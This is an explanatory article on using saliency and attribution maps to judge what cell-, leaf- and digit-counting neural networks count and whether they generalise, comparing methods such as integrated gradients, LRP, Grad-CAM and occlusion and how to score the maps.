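# Saliency maps as evidence of what a neural network counts, and whether they show that it will generalise

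## What saliency maps and counting networks are, and what the maps are asked to show

A saliency map is a grid of scores for how much each pixel or region of a picture contributed to one output of a neural network. Researchers who train networks to count things in pictures, such as cells or pedestrians, lay these maps over the pictures and use them to argue that the network counts the right objects. Some also argue that the network will count well on pictures unlike those it learned from. *Using Deep Learning for Segmentation and Counting within Microscopy Data* (Hernández, Sultan and Pande, 2018) draws both conclusions from one set of maps.

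Hernández and colleagues' system counts cells in two stages. One network turns a microscope image into a foreground mask, with cells in white and everything else in black. Another network receives only the mask and estimates the number of cells and its own uncertainty. The images came from the Broad Institute's *Synthetic cells*, a public collection of simulated microscope images of 1 to 100 cells each. They trained the counting network on 7,680 masks and measured an average error of 2.4 cells on images they had held back.

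Hernández and colleagues then applied a saliency method to the counting network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This loss combines the gap between the predicted and true counts with the predicted uncertainty. The cells' outlines stood out on the resulting maps, and seemed to do so whatever the number, size and orientation of the cells. The team took this as "emphasizing the general applicability of the model".

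The observation about outlines is credible, but it rests on visual inspection. The paper prints five maps and gives no score for how well they match the cells. The conclusion about general applicability has much weaker support. All the images came from one simulator, which matched the cell areas to the average of a single human cell line. The cell counts range from 1 to 100 but take at most 24 different values, because all the images in each column of a simulated 24-column laboratory plate share one count. Every count in the held-back images had therefore almost certainly appeared in training.

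Three of the five printed maps are for images that the network miscounted. It counted 93.5 cells in an image of 100 with a lot of overlap, 22.8 in an image of 18 that included a few oddly shaped cells, and 11.9 in an image of 14 blurred cells. Hernández and colleagues use the maps to explain the errors. They say the crowded image has a large clump with no highlighted edge, and the oddly shaped cells have extra edges that the network may have counted. That may be right, but a network that converted the total length of outline into a number would make errors in the same directions, since overlap hides outline and irregular shapes add it. The trouble with irregular cells is also hard to reconcile with general applicability.

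### Networks that count

The networks in these studies are mostly convolutional, which means they have layers of filters, small grids of numbers that slide across an image. At each position the filter multiplies the pixel values under it by its own numbers and adds up the results. One filter might give high values along vertical edges and values near zero elsewhere. Its output forms a new grid, and the filters in the next layer slide across that grid. In a typical counting network, the last few layers combine all the grids into an answer through weighted sums. Training adjusts the filters and weights until the answers for a large set of labelled images come close to the labels. For counting, the label can be just a number, such as "14", that doesn't indicate what a cell is or where the cells are.

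Apart from its uncertainty estimate, the microscopy network outputs a single number, which makes it a count regressor. The number need not be whole, so the output for an image of 18 cells can be 22.8. A count classifier has one output for each possible count and predicts the count whose output scores highest. Seguí, Pujol and Vitrià (2015), in *Learning to count with deep object features*, trained one on images of up to five handwritten digits, with the number of even digits as the only label. It had six outputs, for zero to five, and was right 93.8% of the time. Seguí and colleagues recommend classifiers where the counts stay small and regression where they grow large. A classifier also cannot predict a count higher than those it has outputs for, which in this case means any count above five.

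Some models produce a density map, whose values add up to the count. The idea goes back to *Learning To Count Objects in Images* (Lempitsky and Zisserman, 2010). They had people put one dot on each object in the training images, replaced each dot with a small blob whose values sum to one, and fitted a model to predict the blobs. Adding up the predicted values over any region estimates the number of objects in it. In one example, the predicted values in two rectangles containing 6 and 10 cells summed to 6.52 and 9.37.

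A density map looks much like a saliency map, with bright patches where the objects are, but it is the model's answer, and anyone can check it against the dots marking the objects. A saliency map is a calculation of how that answer depends on the image, and there is usually no correct version to compare it with.

### Saliency maps, activation maps and the human eye

Hernández and colleagues took their saliency method from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It starts from one image *I* and one output *S* of the network. For each pixel, a computer calculates the derivative of *S* with respect to that pixel's value, which is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. In a grey-scale image, the score for the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is the size of that derivative, ignoring its sign:

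*M*ᵢⱼ = |∂*S* / ∂*I*ᵢⱼ|

Such a score is called an attribution, whatever method produced it. Simonyan and colleagues justify the formula by treating the network as approximately linear near the image, so that *S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where the large entries of *w* mark the influential pixels. The approximation holds only for small changes to the image. Erasing a whole cell from a mask is a large change, so the output may change by more or less than the derivatives at that cell imply.

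Another common method, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient of the output with respect to the filter responses in the last convolutional layer, uses those gradients to weight the responses, adds them together and keeps the positive part (*Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 survey). *Enhancing Cell Counting through MLOps* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to two cell-counting models and concluded from the heatmaps that both "successfully capture the cells". Researchers have also drawn maps for networks that count plant leaves, and for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

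Activation maps and saliency maps are easy to confuse because both appear as coloured overlays. An activation map shows the raw response of one filter across the image. A filter can respond strongly to every cell even when later layers give its response no weight. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses one technique to show which patterns excite a given set of filter responses, and a separate experiment that covers parts of the image to find which ones affect the classifier's output.

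Seguí and colleagues were less careful about this. They printed green highlights over the even digits in their images and wrote that the network "specifically fires on even digits". The highlights show activation patterns. To choose which ones to display, they trained an additional classifier to distinguish images of even digits from images of odd ones, and showed the patterns that pushed it towards "even". This is decent evidence that the network's layers carry information about which digits are even, but it doesn't show how much the count output depends on the patterns displayed.

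A unit can also appear to respond to number by chance. An earlier study had reported that 9.6% of the units in an object-recognition network respond selectively to the number of objects in an image. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) objected that the earlier study had searched a very large number of units, about a hundred times the number of test images. The paper points out that, with few enough images, such a search finds "number" units even in an untrained network with random weights.

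"Saliency" also has an older meaning in the study of vision, where it refers to whatever draws the human eye. A saliency map in this sense predicts where people will look in a picture. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) is about networks that make this prediction. A bright red cell among grey ones is salient to a person even if it doesn't affect a network's count.

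### Shortcuts, and tests on unfamiliar images

The training distribution is the population of images from which the training images are a sample. In the microscopy study, this population is all the images the simulator can produce at its chosen settings. Researchers usually take their test images from the same population. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ from those in the training distribution in a stated way, such as having smaller cells, or triangles instead of circles.

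The distinction matters because of shortcuts, cues that predict the count in the training images but not in general. Suppose every cell covers about 300 pixels. A network can then get close to the right count by measuring the white area and dividing by 300. This rule will work just as well on new images from the same source, but on an image of ten cells that cover 150 pixels each, it returns five. *Synthetic cells* seems to allow this shortcut, because when the simulator matches cell areas to one average, images with more cells will generally have more white area, even though overlap reduces it somewhat.

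*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general point with a toy problem, in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were larger and always appeared in certain corners. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and testing it on similar images would not show which rule it used. A test set with randomised object sizes would expose the white-pixel rule. The network had actually learned to use position, and when the researchers controlled for position, its accuracy fell to chance.

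An experimenter who suspects the area shortcut can remove it from the training images. *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* (Wu, Zhang and Shu, 2018) did this with a classifier trained to count one to six white circles on a black background, where the number of circles was statistically independent of their total area. The classifier was almost perfect on new images of the same kind. Its accuracy dropped to 45% on triangles, and it most often counted three triangles as four. Its accuracy was 42% on black circles against a white background. Even without the area shortcut, the classifier had learned a rule that depended on what the training objects looked like.

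### Three claims that one map is made to support

A single map with bright cells on a dark ground can seem to support three separate claims.

The influence claim is that these regions affected this output, for this image. A counting rule is the function from images to numbers that the network actually computes, and the counting-rule claim is that this function tracks the number of these objects. The generalisation claim is that the rule will keep working for new objects, new sizes and larger numbers. Hernández and colleagues move from outlines on a map to general applicability within two sentences, without separately testing the counting-rule claim that would have to connect them.

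A saliency map bears directly on the influence claim if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the output depends on and doesn't just look plausible to a person. Experimenters can check this by altering regions of the input. The output should change when they alter bright regions and stay roughly the same when they alter dark ones. The map should also change when they replace the network's trained weights with random ones, since a map that stays much the same depends little on what the network learned.

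Knowing where the influential pixels lie is not enough to support the counting-rule claim, because the total outline length and the number of closed outlines both depend on the pixels at the edges of objects. To control for outline length when they retrained their classifier on outline drawings, Wu and colleagues scaled the objects so that the total number of edge pixels was distributed in nearly the same way for every count. *Locally orderless networks* (2024) reports a related problem in a task that involved area, not counting. Its saliency maps, which are also gradients of the loss, showed one type of network relying on boundaries, and using the interiors as well only at larger settings. Bright outlines are therefore compatible with a rule about area, and a rule about outline length is no less likely to produce them. To support the counting-rule claim, the network's output should follow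 the number of objects both in images where the number changes while area and outline length stay fixed, and in images where area and outline length change while the number stays fixed.

The generalisation claim needs out-of-distribution tests, one for each kind of novelty it covers, because a network that succeeds with new sizes may still fail with new shapes. A map of a familiar image can give a reason for doubt, for instance if the bright regions lie on the background, much more easily than a reason for confidence. Wu's classifier was almost perfect on circles, and a map could have put every bright pixel on a circle without indicating that triangles would cut the accuracy by more than half. For the microscopy network, the relevant tests would use masks with cells half the usual size, masks with 150 cells, or masks from real microscopes. Hernández and colleagues list training on more real-world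 datasets among their plans for future work.

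## Choosing the output to explain and computing the map

A saliency method explains one number, which someone has to choose. In object recognition, this is usually the output for the correct class (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Covering the cat in a photo lowers the score for "cat", but pasting in another cat probably doesn't. The classes of a count classifier are ordered by number, so an image of five objects stops showing five if an object is either removed or added.

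Suppose such a classifier processes an image of five objects. An experimenter covers one object and then, in a separate trial, adds one to the original image. These are invented probabilities for each count:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 | 4.98 |
| One object covered | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 4.02 |
| One object added | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 6.00 |

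The expected count is the sum of each possible count multiplied by its probability. It drops by 0.96 when the experimenter covers an object and rises by 1.02 when they add one. The probability of "five" falls by 0.85 in both cases. A region with a negative score in a map for "five" may therefore be raising or lowering the count, and the map doesn't show which.

Another drawback of probabilities is that each one depends on the scores of all the classes. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores *S*ₖ into probabilities, *p*ₖ = exp(*S*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ). As Simonyan and colleagues noted, the probability of a class can rise just because other classes' scores have dropped, so they used the raw score instead. In counting, "five" can become more probable because something in the image lowered the score for "four".

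The contrast between two neighbouring counts, *S*₅ − *S*₄, equals the logarithm of *p*₅/*p*₄, the odds of five against four. In the example, those odds are 15 to 1 for five in the original image and about 18 to 1 against five when an object is removed. When an object is added, five stays well ahead of four because "four" has almost no probability. The contrast therefore picks out the evidence that there are five objects rather than four. Finding evidence about a sixth object requires the contrast between six and five. If the last layer is a weighted sum, as it usually is, subtracting the weights for "four" from the weights for "five" gives a single output that any saliency method can explain.

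The expected count has weaknesses too. A classifier that gives four and six a probability of 0.5 each has an expected count of five. The gradient of the expected count can also be misleadingly small. By the chain rule, the derivative of the expected count *E* with respect to a pixel is a weighted sum of the derivatives of the raw scores, with weights *p*ₖ(*k* − *E*). For the original image, the weights are about −0.06 for "four", 0.02 for "five" and 0.04 for "six". If the classifier were certain, the weights and the gradient would all be zero, although covering an object would still lower the count by one. For a confident classifier, the expected count therefore works better with a method that makes large changes to the image than with a plain gradient.

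The expected count is the right output to explain when the claim is that certain regions contribute to the number. The contrast suits a particular mistake or a close decision, such as an image of four objects that the classifier labels "five". The raw score of a single class is useful for examining what supports that label, and its map is preferably shown next to the maps for the counts just above and below.

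A count regressor has only one count to explain, and for a density map the natural choice is the sum over the whole map or one region. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, advise against simplifying a regressor's output into a decision such as "more than ten cells", because different functions can share a decision boundary. For example, a price *P* and the quantity *P*²/1000 both cross 1,000 at the same point but behave differently elsewhere, so an explanation of the decision can't show which of the two the model computes.

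Explaining the loss, as Hernández and colleagues did for their cell counter, produces a map that does not reflect the count alone. If the loss contains the squared counting error, that term's gradient is proportional to the error, so when the count is exactly right it is zero and leaves only any contribution from the uncertainty estimate. Letzgus and colleagues say that how to explain a prediction and its uncertainty together is still an open question.

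### Seven ways to compute a map

| Method | What it returns for a count | Finest detail | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Change in the count per unit of brightness | One pixel | None, once the absolute value removes it |
| Gradient times input | The same rate multiplied by the pixel's brightness | One pixel | Both |
| Integrated gradients | Shares of the count minus the baseline's count | One pixel | Both |
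| Guided backpropagation | A filtered gradient, with no meaningful total | One pixel | Evidence for a higher count only |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Shares of the count, less whatever the network's constants absorb | One pixel | Both, under the usual rules |
| Grad-CAM | A weighted sum of filter responses | One position in the last convolutional layer | Evidence for a higher count only |
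| Occlusion | The drop in the count when a patch covers a region | One patch | Both |

Simonyan and colleagues' plain gradient method scores pixel *i* by |∂*S*/∂*I*ᵢ|. In a colour image each pixel has three derivatives, and the method uses the largest absolute value. Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the absolute value hides whether a pixel contributes positively or negatively to the output. In a map for a counting network, something that adds to the count can therefore look as bright as something that reduces it.

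A more serious problem appears when the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). A ReLU, the standard unit in these networks, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1.

Applying this function to every pixel and adding up the results gives a simple counter. If every object is a single pixel of brightness 2 on a black background, the counter is always correct. For example, an image with three objects gives 3, covering one gives 2, and adding one gives 4. But the gradient is 0 at every object, because making a bright pixel slightly brighter doesn't change the output. The gradient is 1 at every black pixel, because brightening it would begin to add an object, so the saliency map highlights everything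 except the objects.

Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's value:

*R*ᵢ = *I*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*I*ᵢ

These scores are the pixels' exact contributions in a purely linear network, but they are zero everywhere for the tiny counter because each pixel has either zero brightness or zero gradient.

Multiplying by the input also makes maps look better than they are. Ancona and colleagues observe that it often sharpens a map, and that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. The effect is extreme on masks like those in the microscopy study, which show white cells on black. If the software codes black as zero, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network does, and the whole map lands on the cells. The black gaps between neighbouring cells can't show up at all, even though they may matter a great deal to the count.

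### Integrated gradients and the total for each object

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with levelling off by looking at more than one image. It starts from a baseline *B*, often a black image, and fades in the real image in small steps. At each step a computer calculates the gradient. The attribution of a pixel is its average gradient over all the steps, multiplied by the difference between its value in the image and in the baseline:

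*R*ᵢ = (*I*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*B* + *t*(*I* − *B*))/∂*I*ᵢ d*t*

These attributions have the property of completeness, which means they add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image:

Σᵢ *R*ᵢ = *S*(*I*) − *S*(*B*)

In the tiny counter, each object's pixel increases from 0 to 2. Its gradient is 1 for the first half of that range and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is ½ and the object's attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The background's attribution is 0.

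The same holds for any ideal counter whose output is a sum of terms, one for each region, where a term is 1 if its region contains an object and 0 if it is blank. Integrated gradients for the whole sum are the sum of those for each term, and a pixel gets zero attribution from any term that doesn't depend on it. With a blank baseline, completeness then means that the attributions in each region containing an object add up to 1 − 0 = 1. Plain gradients don't have to add up to 1 in each of these regions, because they measure the slope at the end of the path and not the rise along it.

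When objects overlap, the output may no longer split into separate terms. Completeness still fixes the total attribution for the image, but not how it is divided among the objects, and that division can be arbitrary. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from zero to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, assigns half to each. A network that counts a cell only if it detects both halves might work like this, and integrated gradients would then assign the whole count for that cell to the fainter half.

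They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offer four replacement sets of properties. A correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate, because, as Letzgus and colleagues remark, rescaling can give any method the right total without making those scores any more accurate.

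Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the map's total within 5% of *S*(*I*) − *S*(*B*). They recommend comparing the two and adding steps if they don't match. For an image of 100 cells, 5% is five cells, so a counting study may need a closer match.

The attributions on an object need to be added with their signs, because some can be negative. In a network that grades eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside. Similarly, when a network counts cells, a cell with attributions totalling 1.4 on its outline and −0.4 in its interior would contribute 1 to the count. Adding absolute values would give 1.8, and including only the outline would give 1.4.

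### Passing the output back through the network

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes how the gradient travels back from the output to the pixels. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was active for this image. Guided backpropagation also blocks the gradient if its value at that point is negative:

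*G*(before the ReLU) = *G*(after the ReLU), if the ReLU's input and *G*(after the ReLU) are both positive; otherwise 0

Here *G* is the signal travelling backwards. As *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a pixel stands out only if at least one path connects it to the output entirely through active units and positive derivatives. The resulting maps are crisp, with fewer highlighted pixels. For a counting output, they show features that raise the count through such paths but not features that lower it, and their values don't add up to a number of objects. The tiny counter's map is blank because its ReLUs are inactive at the objects and the returning signal is negative everywhere else. A map can also be crisp without reflecting what the network learned.

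Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output itself among the pixels. It starts with an amount called relevance at the output. *AudioMNIST* (2018), which applies LRP to recordings of spoken digits, points out that the user sets this amount; for a count regressor, the predicted count is the obvious choice. The relevance then moves back one layer at a time. Let *a*ⱼ be the activation of unit *j*, *w*ⱼₖ the weight of its connection to unit *k* in the next layer, and *z*ⱼₖ = *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ its contribution to that unit. The simplest rule divides the relevance of unit *k* in proportion to the contributions:

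*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*z*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ

The shares into which each unit's relevance is divided add up to that relevance, so every layer has the same total, a property called conservation. If a network predicts 13 leaves, the pixel scores should add up to 13. The constants that networks add to their weighted sums can break conservation by absorbing some of the relevance, unless the rule leaves them out.

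Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris, in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks For Regression In Leaf Counting*, used LRP and guided backpropagation on a network that predicts the number of leaves on a plant. They chose a version of LRP called the α-β rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately:

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (α × *z*⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *z*⁺ᵢₖ − β × *z*⁻ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *z*⁻ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts of a contribution. If a unit has inputs of both kinds, the rule conserves relevance as long as α − β = 1. Dobrescu and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 1, and showed positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. Both methods highlighted the edges of the leaves, but only the LRP maps showed negative evidence.

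The amount of blue in such a map is hard to interpret. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 has inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −3 to it. The simplest rule gives them relevances of 3, 1 and −3, and the α-β rule gives them 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Both sets add up to 1, and the α-β rule keeps the values from growing when contributions nearly cancel. But if the negative contribution were −0.01 instead of −3, the α-β rule would still give it −1. Blue on a leaf shows that some connections pushed the count down, but its strength depends partly on the choice of β.

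LRP also depends on how a network is built, as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that have the same output for every input but different LRP attributions. Two networks that always produce the same counts can therefore have different maps. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP, the ε-rule, gives the same result as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Agreement between these two methods on such a network is therefore not independent evidence for the map.

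### Coarse maps and covered patches

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and never returns to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight the grid *A*ᵏ of each filter *k* by its average gradient over all *Z* positions, and the map *L* is the positive part of the weighted sum:

*g*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ *g*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

The output *S* can be any differentiable quantity, so the method applies to a count regressor without modification. Setting negative values to zero removes the regions that lower the count, but reversing the sign of the gradients gives a separate map of them.

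The grid is coarse, with 14 × 14 positions in the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. An image of 100 cells would have fewer than two positions per cell, too few to show whether the network separates neighbours. Grad-CAM can also miss some objects when an image has several of the same kind. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, describes a modified version, Grad-CAM++, that aims to fix this. The survey also notes that methods of this family don't suit transformers, which some versions of CLIP use, and that researchers combine attention values with gradients for those models.

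The formula gives more than a rough location when a count regressor simply averages each filter's grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages. The map before the final ReLU then adds up exactly to the predicted count, apart from the constant term, so it is effectively a density map learned without dots marking the objects. The final ReLU sets any negative values to zero, so if there are any, the map no longer adds up to the count.

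Occlusion is the most direct method. The experimenter covers a region *P* with a plain patch, runs the network again and records the drop in the output:

*R*(*P*) = *S*(*I*) − *S*(*I* with *P* covered)

Moving the patch across the image produces the map. When Dobrescu and colleagues covered one leaf of a plant with a black box, the predicted count fell from 13 to 12, so that leaf's score is 1 leaf. The tiny counter's map also has a score of 1 at each object and 0 elsewhere. A negative score means that covering the region raised the count.

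The result depends on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph where only larger patches single out the main subject. In counting, a patch much smaller than a cell may leave the count unchanged wherever it is placed, while a thin patch across the middle of a cell might make the network count it as two. A patch that covers three cells gives their joint effect. It makes sense to match the patch to the size of the object, or to cover each object's exact outline if it is known. The method is also slow, because the network has to run once for every patch position, and the patch itself may be unlike anything in the training images.

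Occlusion and Grad-CAM often rank the importance of image regions differently. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions. Guided backpropagation had a lower correlation with occlusion, at 0.168. These were object classifiers, so the figures may differ for networks that count, but they are low enough that the choice of method could change a study's conclusion.

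### Why 13, and rather than what?

To explain why a network predicted 13, we need to say what we are comparing 13 with. The regions that explain why it predicted 13 rather than 0 may differ from those that explain why it predicted 13 rather than 12. A classifier has a natural comparison, such as cat or not cat, but a regressor's output has no built-in threshold. Letzgus and colleagues therefore argue that the user should choose a reference value *y*₀ and explain the difference, *S*(*I*) − *y*₀.

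They illustrate this with an auction in which one person bids 1,100 and another 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Each bidder gets roughly half the credit for the price if it is measured from zero, but only the higher bidder gets any if it is measured from the seller's minimum of 1,000.

In a more realistic test, they trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs and drew LRP maps against reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. For a 96-year-old, almost the whole face explained why the estimate was above 10, but mainly the area around the eyes explained why it was above 80. The scores in each map added up to approximately the predicted age minus the reference. The paper shows only three hand-picked faces, so this illustrates how much the reference can matter but doesn't prove that the maps are right.

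For LRP, subtracting the reference from the output leaves the map essentially the same, because it only changes a constant in the last layer. Letzgus and colleagues instead retrain the network to predict the difference, or rewrite its last layers so that the reference absorbs the largest activations. They compared the results with Shapley values on five small datasets with 4 to 13 input variables. Compared with simply rescaling the original scores, rewriting the layers reduced the error by over 22%, and retraining reduced it by 17%. None of the datasets contained images, so it isn't clear how much either method would help on a counting network.

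Zero is a more sensible reference for counting than for age, because each object should add the same amount. A nearby reference is more useful for tracking down an error, such as when the network reports 13 leaves on a plant that has 12. But a reference value of 12 doesn't determine the reference image, since removing any one leaf from a plant with 13 gives an image with 12. If the baseline for integrated gradients is the same photograph with the top leaf edited out, all the attribution falls on that leaf, because no other pixel differs. With an ideal counter, averaging over 13 baselines, each missing a different leaf, would give every leaf 1/13. Both maps sum to one, and both correctly explain why the count is 13 rather than 12.

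The blank baseline also needs checking. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input for which the model's output is close to zero. A blank image may not meet this condition for a counting network. *Synthetic cells* has no empty images, so a network trained on it has never received one. If it outputs 2.5 for a black mask, the attributions for an image that it counts as 18 will add up to 15.5. Running the network on the baseline quickly shows whether the totals can represent whole objects.

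The colour of the baseline matters too. Integrated gradients multiplies by *I*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ, so a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets no attribution. With a black baseline, the black circles on white that Wu and colleagues used as a test would get none, and all the attribution would go to the background. The baseline should look like the scene without its objects, which means plain white for those circles and an empty pot of soil for a plant. If several backgrounds are equally plausible, a researcher can average the attributions over them. The averaged attributions then add up to the count minus the average output for the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows.

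## Scoring the map and checking that it depends on training

A coverage score puts a number on the impression that a map "lands on the cells". It is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on the objects to be counted. To compute it, a researcher needs a mask that marks which pixels belong to objects:

*C* = (sum of |*R*ᵢ| over the object pixels) / (sum of |*R*ᵢ| over all pixels)

The absolute values stop positive and negative attributions from cancelling. Suppose the cells have only positive attributions, totalling 10, and the background has only negative ones, totalling −8. The signed total is 2, so the cells' share would be 500%. With absolute values, the share is 10/18, or 56%. Because absolute values remove the sign, a separate score for the positive attributions is also useful.

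A score of 80% is impressive if the cells fill 10% of the image but unremarkable if they fill 70%. Dividing the score, *C*, by the objects' share of the image, *A*, accounts for this difference. The ratio is 8 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the whole image has a ratio of 1, and the highest possible ratio is 1/*A*.

A map can have a high coverage score even if it gives little or no attribution to half the objects. A researcher can measure this unevenness by adding up the signed attributions on each object and dividing the standard deviation of these totals by their mean. The result is 0 when every object has the same total. For example, four cells might have totals of 1, 1, 1 and 1, or 2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0. Both sets add up to 4 and can have the same coverage score, but the unevenness is 0 for the first and 0.95 for the second, where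 two cells account for nearly the whole count.

The saliency method can limit the score. Gradient maps are often brightest along outlines, and some of that brightness falls just outside the object. Widening the mask by a pixel or two captures it, and *A* is then the area of the widened mask. A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map of an image 224 pixels wide has one value for each square of 16 × 16 pixels. If a cell of 100 pixels lies inside one square and the software colours the whole square evenly, the coverage score can't exceed 39%, however accurately the network locates the cell.

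Many studies keep only the pixels above a threshold and measure how well the resulting shape overlaps the mask. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tried this with seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions. The score was the area shared by the shape and the mask, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. At a threshold of 0.3, XRAI scored 0.28 and LIME scored 0.16. At 0.7, XRAI scored 0.15 and LIME scored 0.16. Grad-CAM scored 0.05 on small lesions and 0.17 on large ones, though a large lesion is also easier to overlap by chance. The coverage score needs no threshold, and dividing by *A* allows for size. Aksoy treats overlap as a measure of a map's quality, but a map would score badly if it accurately showed that a network relied on the skin around the lesion.

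The coverage score also needs a comparison with maps that owe nothing to training. Here is an invented example, in which the objects fill 10% of the image:

| Source of the map | Coverage score | Ratio to the objects' share |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 80% | 8.0 |
| Untrained copy with random weights | 75% | 7.5 |
| Edge filter, with no network | 78% | 7.8 |

The 80% in the top row is weak evidence that the network learned to find the objects, because the untrained copy scores only 5 points lower and a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness comes within 2 points. Most of the 80% therefore reflects the image and the saliency method. Even the 5-point difference could be chance, because another set of random weights might score 70% or 82%. A study should use several untrained copies and many images, and report how much the scores vary.

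### Locating objects after training on counts

If a network trained only on counts can also locate the objects, and simpler methods can't, its training has probably led it to them.

Dubost, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks*, tested this on brain scans. They trained count regressors to predict the number of enlarged perivascular spaces, a type of small brain lesion, in each of four brain regions. An expert had put a dot at the centre of every lesion, but the team used the positions of the dots only for testing. They took the local peaks of each map as candidate lesions, ranked them by brightness and counted a candidate as correct if it lay within 6 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of a dot. Accepting more candidates finds more lesions but also produces more false alarms. The scores below summarise this trade-off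 over the range from 0 to 15 false alarms per scan, with 100 as a perfect score, on 1,000 scans that the team had held back:

| Map | Midbrain | Hippocampi | Basal ganglia | Centrum semiovale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 89.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 48.1 |
| Plain gradient | 84.5 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 31.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 79.8 | 80.1 | 70.6 | 51.5 |
| GP-Unet, the team's own method | 81.5 | 85.8 | 69.6 | 51.3 |
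| Brightness of the scan itself | 87.1 | 8.3 | 61.7 | 4.7 |

GP-Unet is a network whose last layer has the same resolution as the scan, so its maps can show small lesions. The bottom row uses the scan itself as the map, which shows how well brightness alone scores. In the midbrain, brightness beats every method except guided backpropagation. The lesions there are the only bright spots left after the software masks out the surrounding fluid, so a good score is little evidence of learning. In the hippocampi, where other structures are also bright, brightness scores 8.3 and the networks' maps score between 71.5 and 85.8, which is strong evidence that the maps contain more than brightness. An untrained copy of the network would be a stricter comparison, since even random filters respond differently to small spots and large bright areas.

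The expert's dots were incomplete. In a separate set of 40 scans, 68% of GP-Unet's false alarms in the centrum semiovale turned out to be perivascular spaces that the expert had not marked, although some were only slightly enlarged. A coverage score based on an incomplete mask would count attributions to these unmarked spaces against the network.

Dubost and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with grids of 35 handwritten digits. They trained some networks to count a chosen digit, such as 4, and others only to report whether it was present. The counting networks generally located the digit better. In one printed example with seven 4s, the counting network's map highlighted all of them about equally, while the other network's map was weaker on two. This makes sense, because detecting a 4 requires only one clear instance, but counting requires all seven. This is only one example, though,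 and the team didn't measure how evenly the maps highlighted the digits.

Mills and Tamblyn (2021), in *Weakly-supervised multi-class object localization using only object counts as labels*, designed a system that locates objects as part of counting them. It divides an image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and passes each square, with a border of surrounding pixels, to a small network. The network outputs a number for each square, and the sum of these numbers is the count. Training compares only the sum with the label. The numbers, arranged by the positions of their squares, form a density map that the network has learned without any dot annotations.

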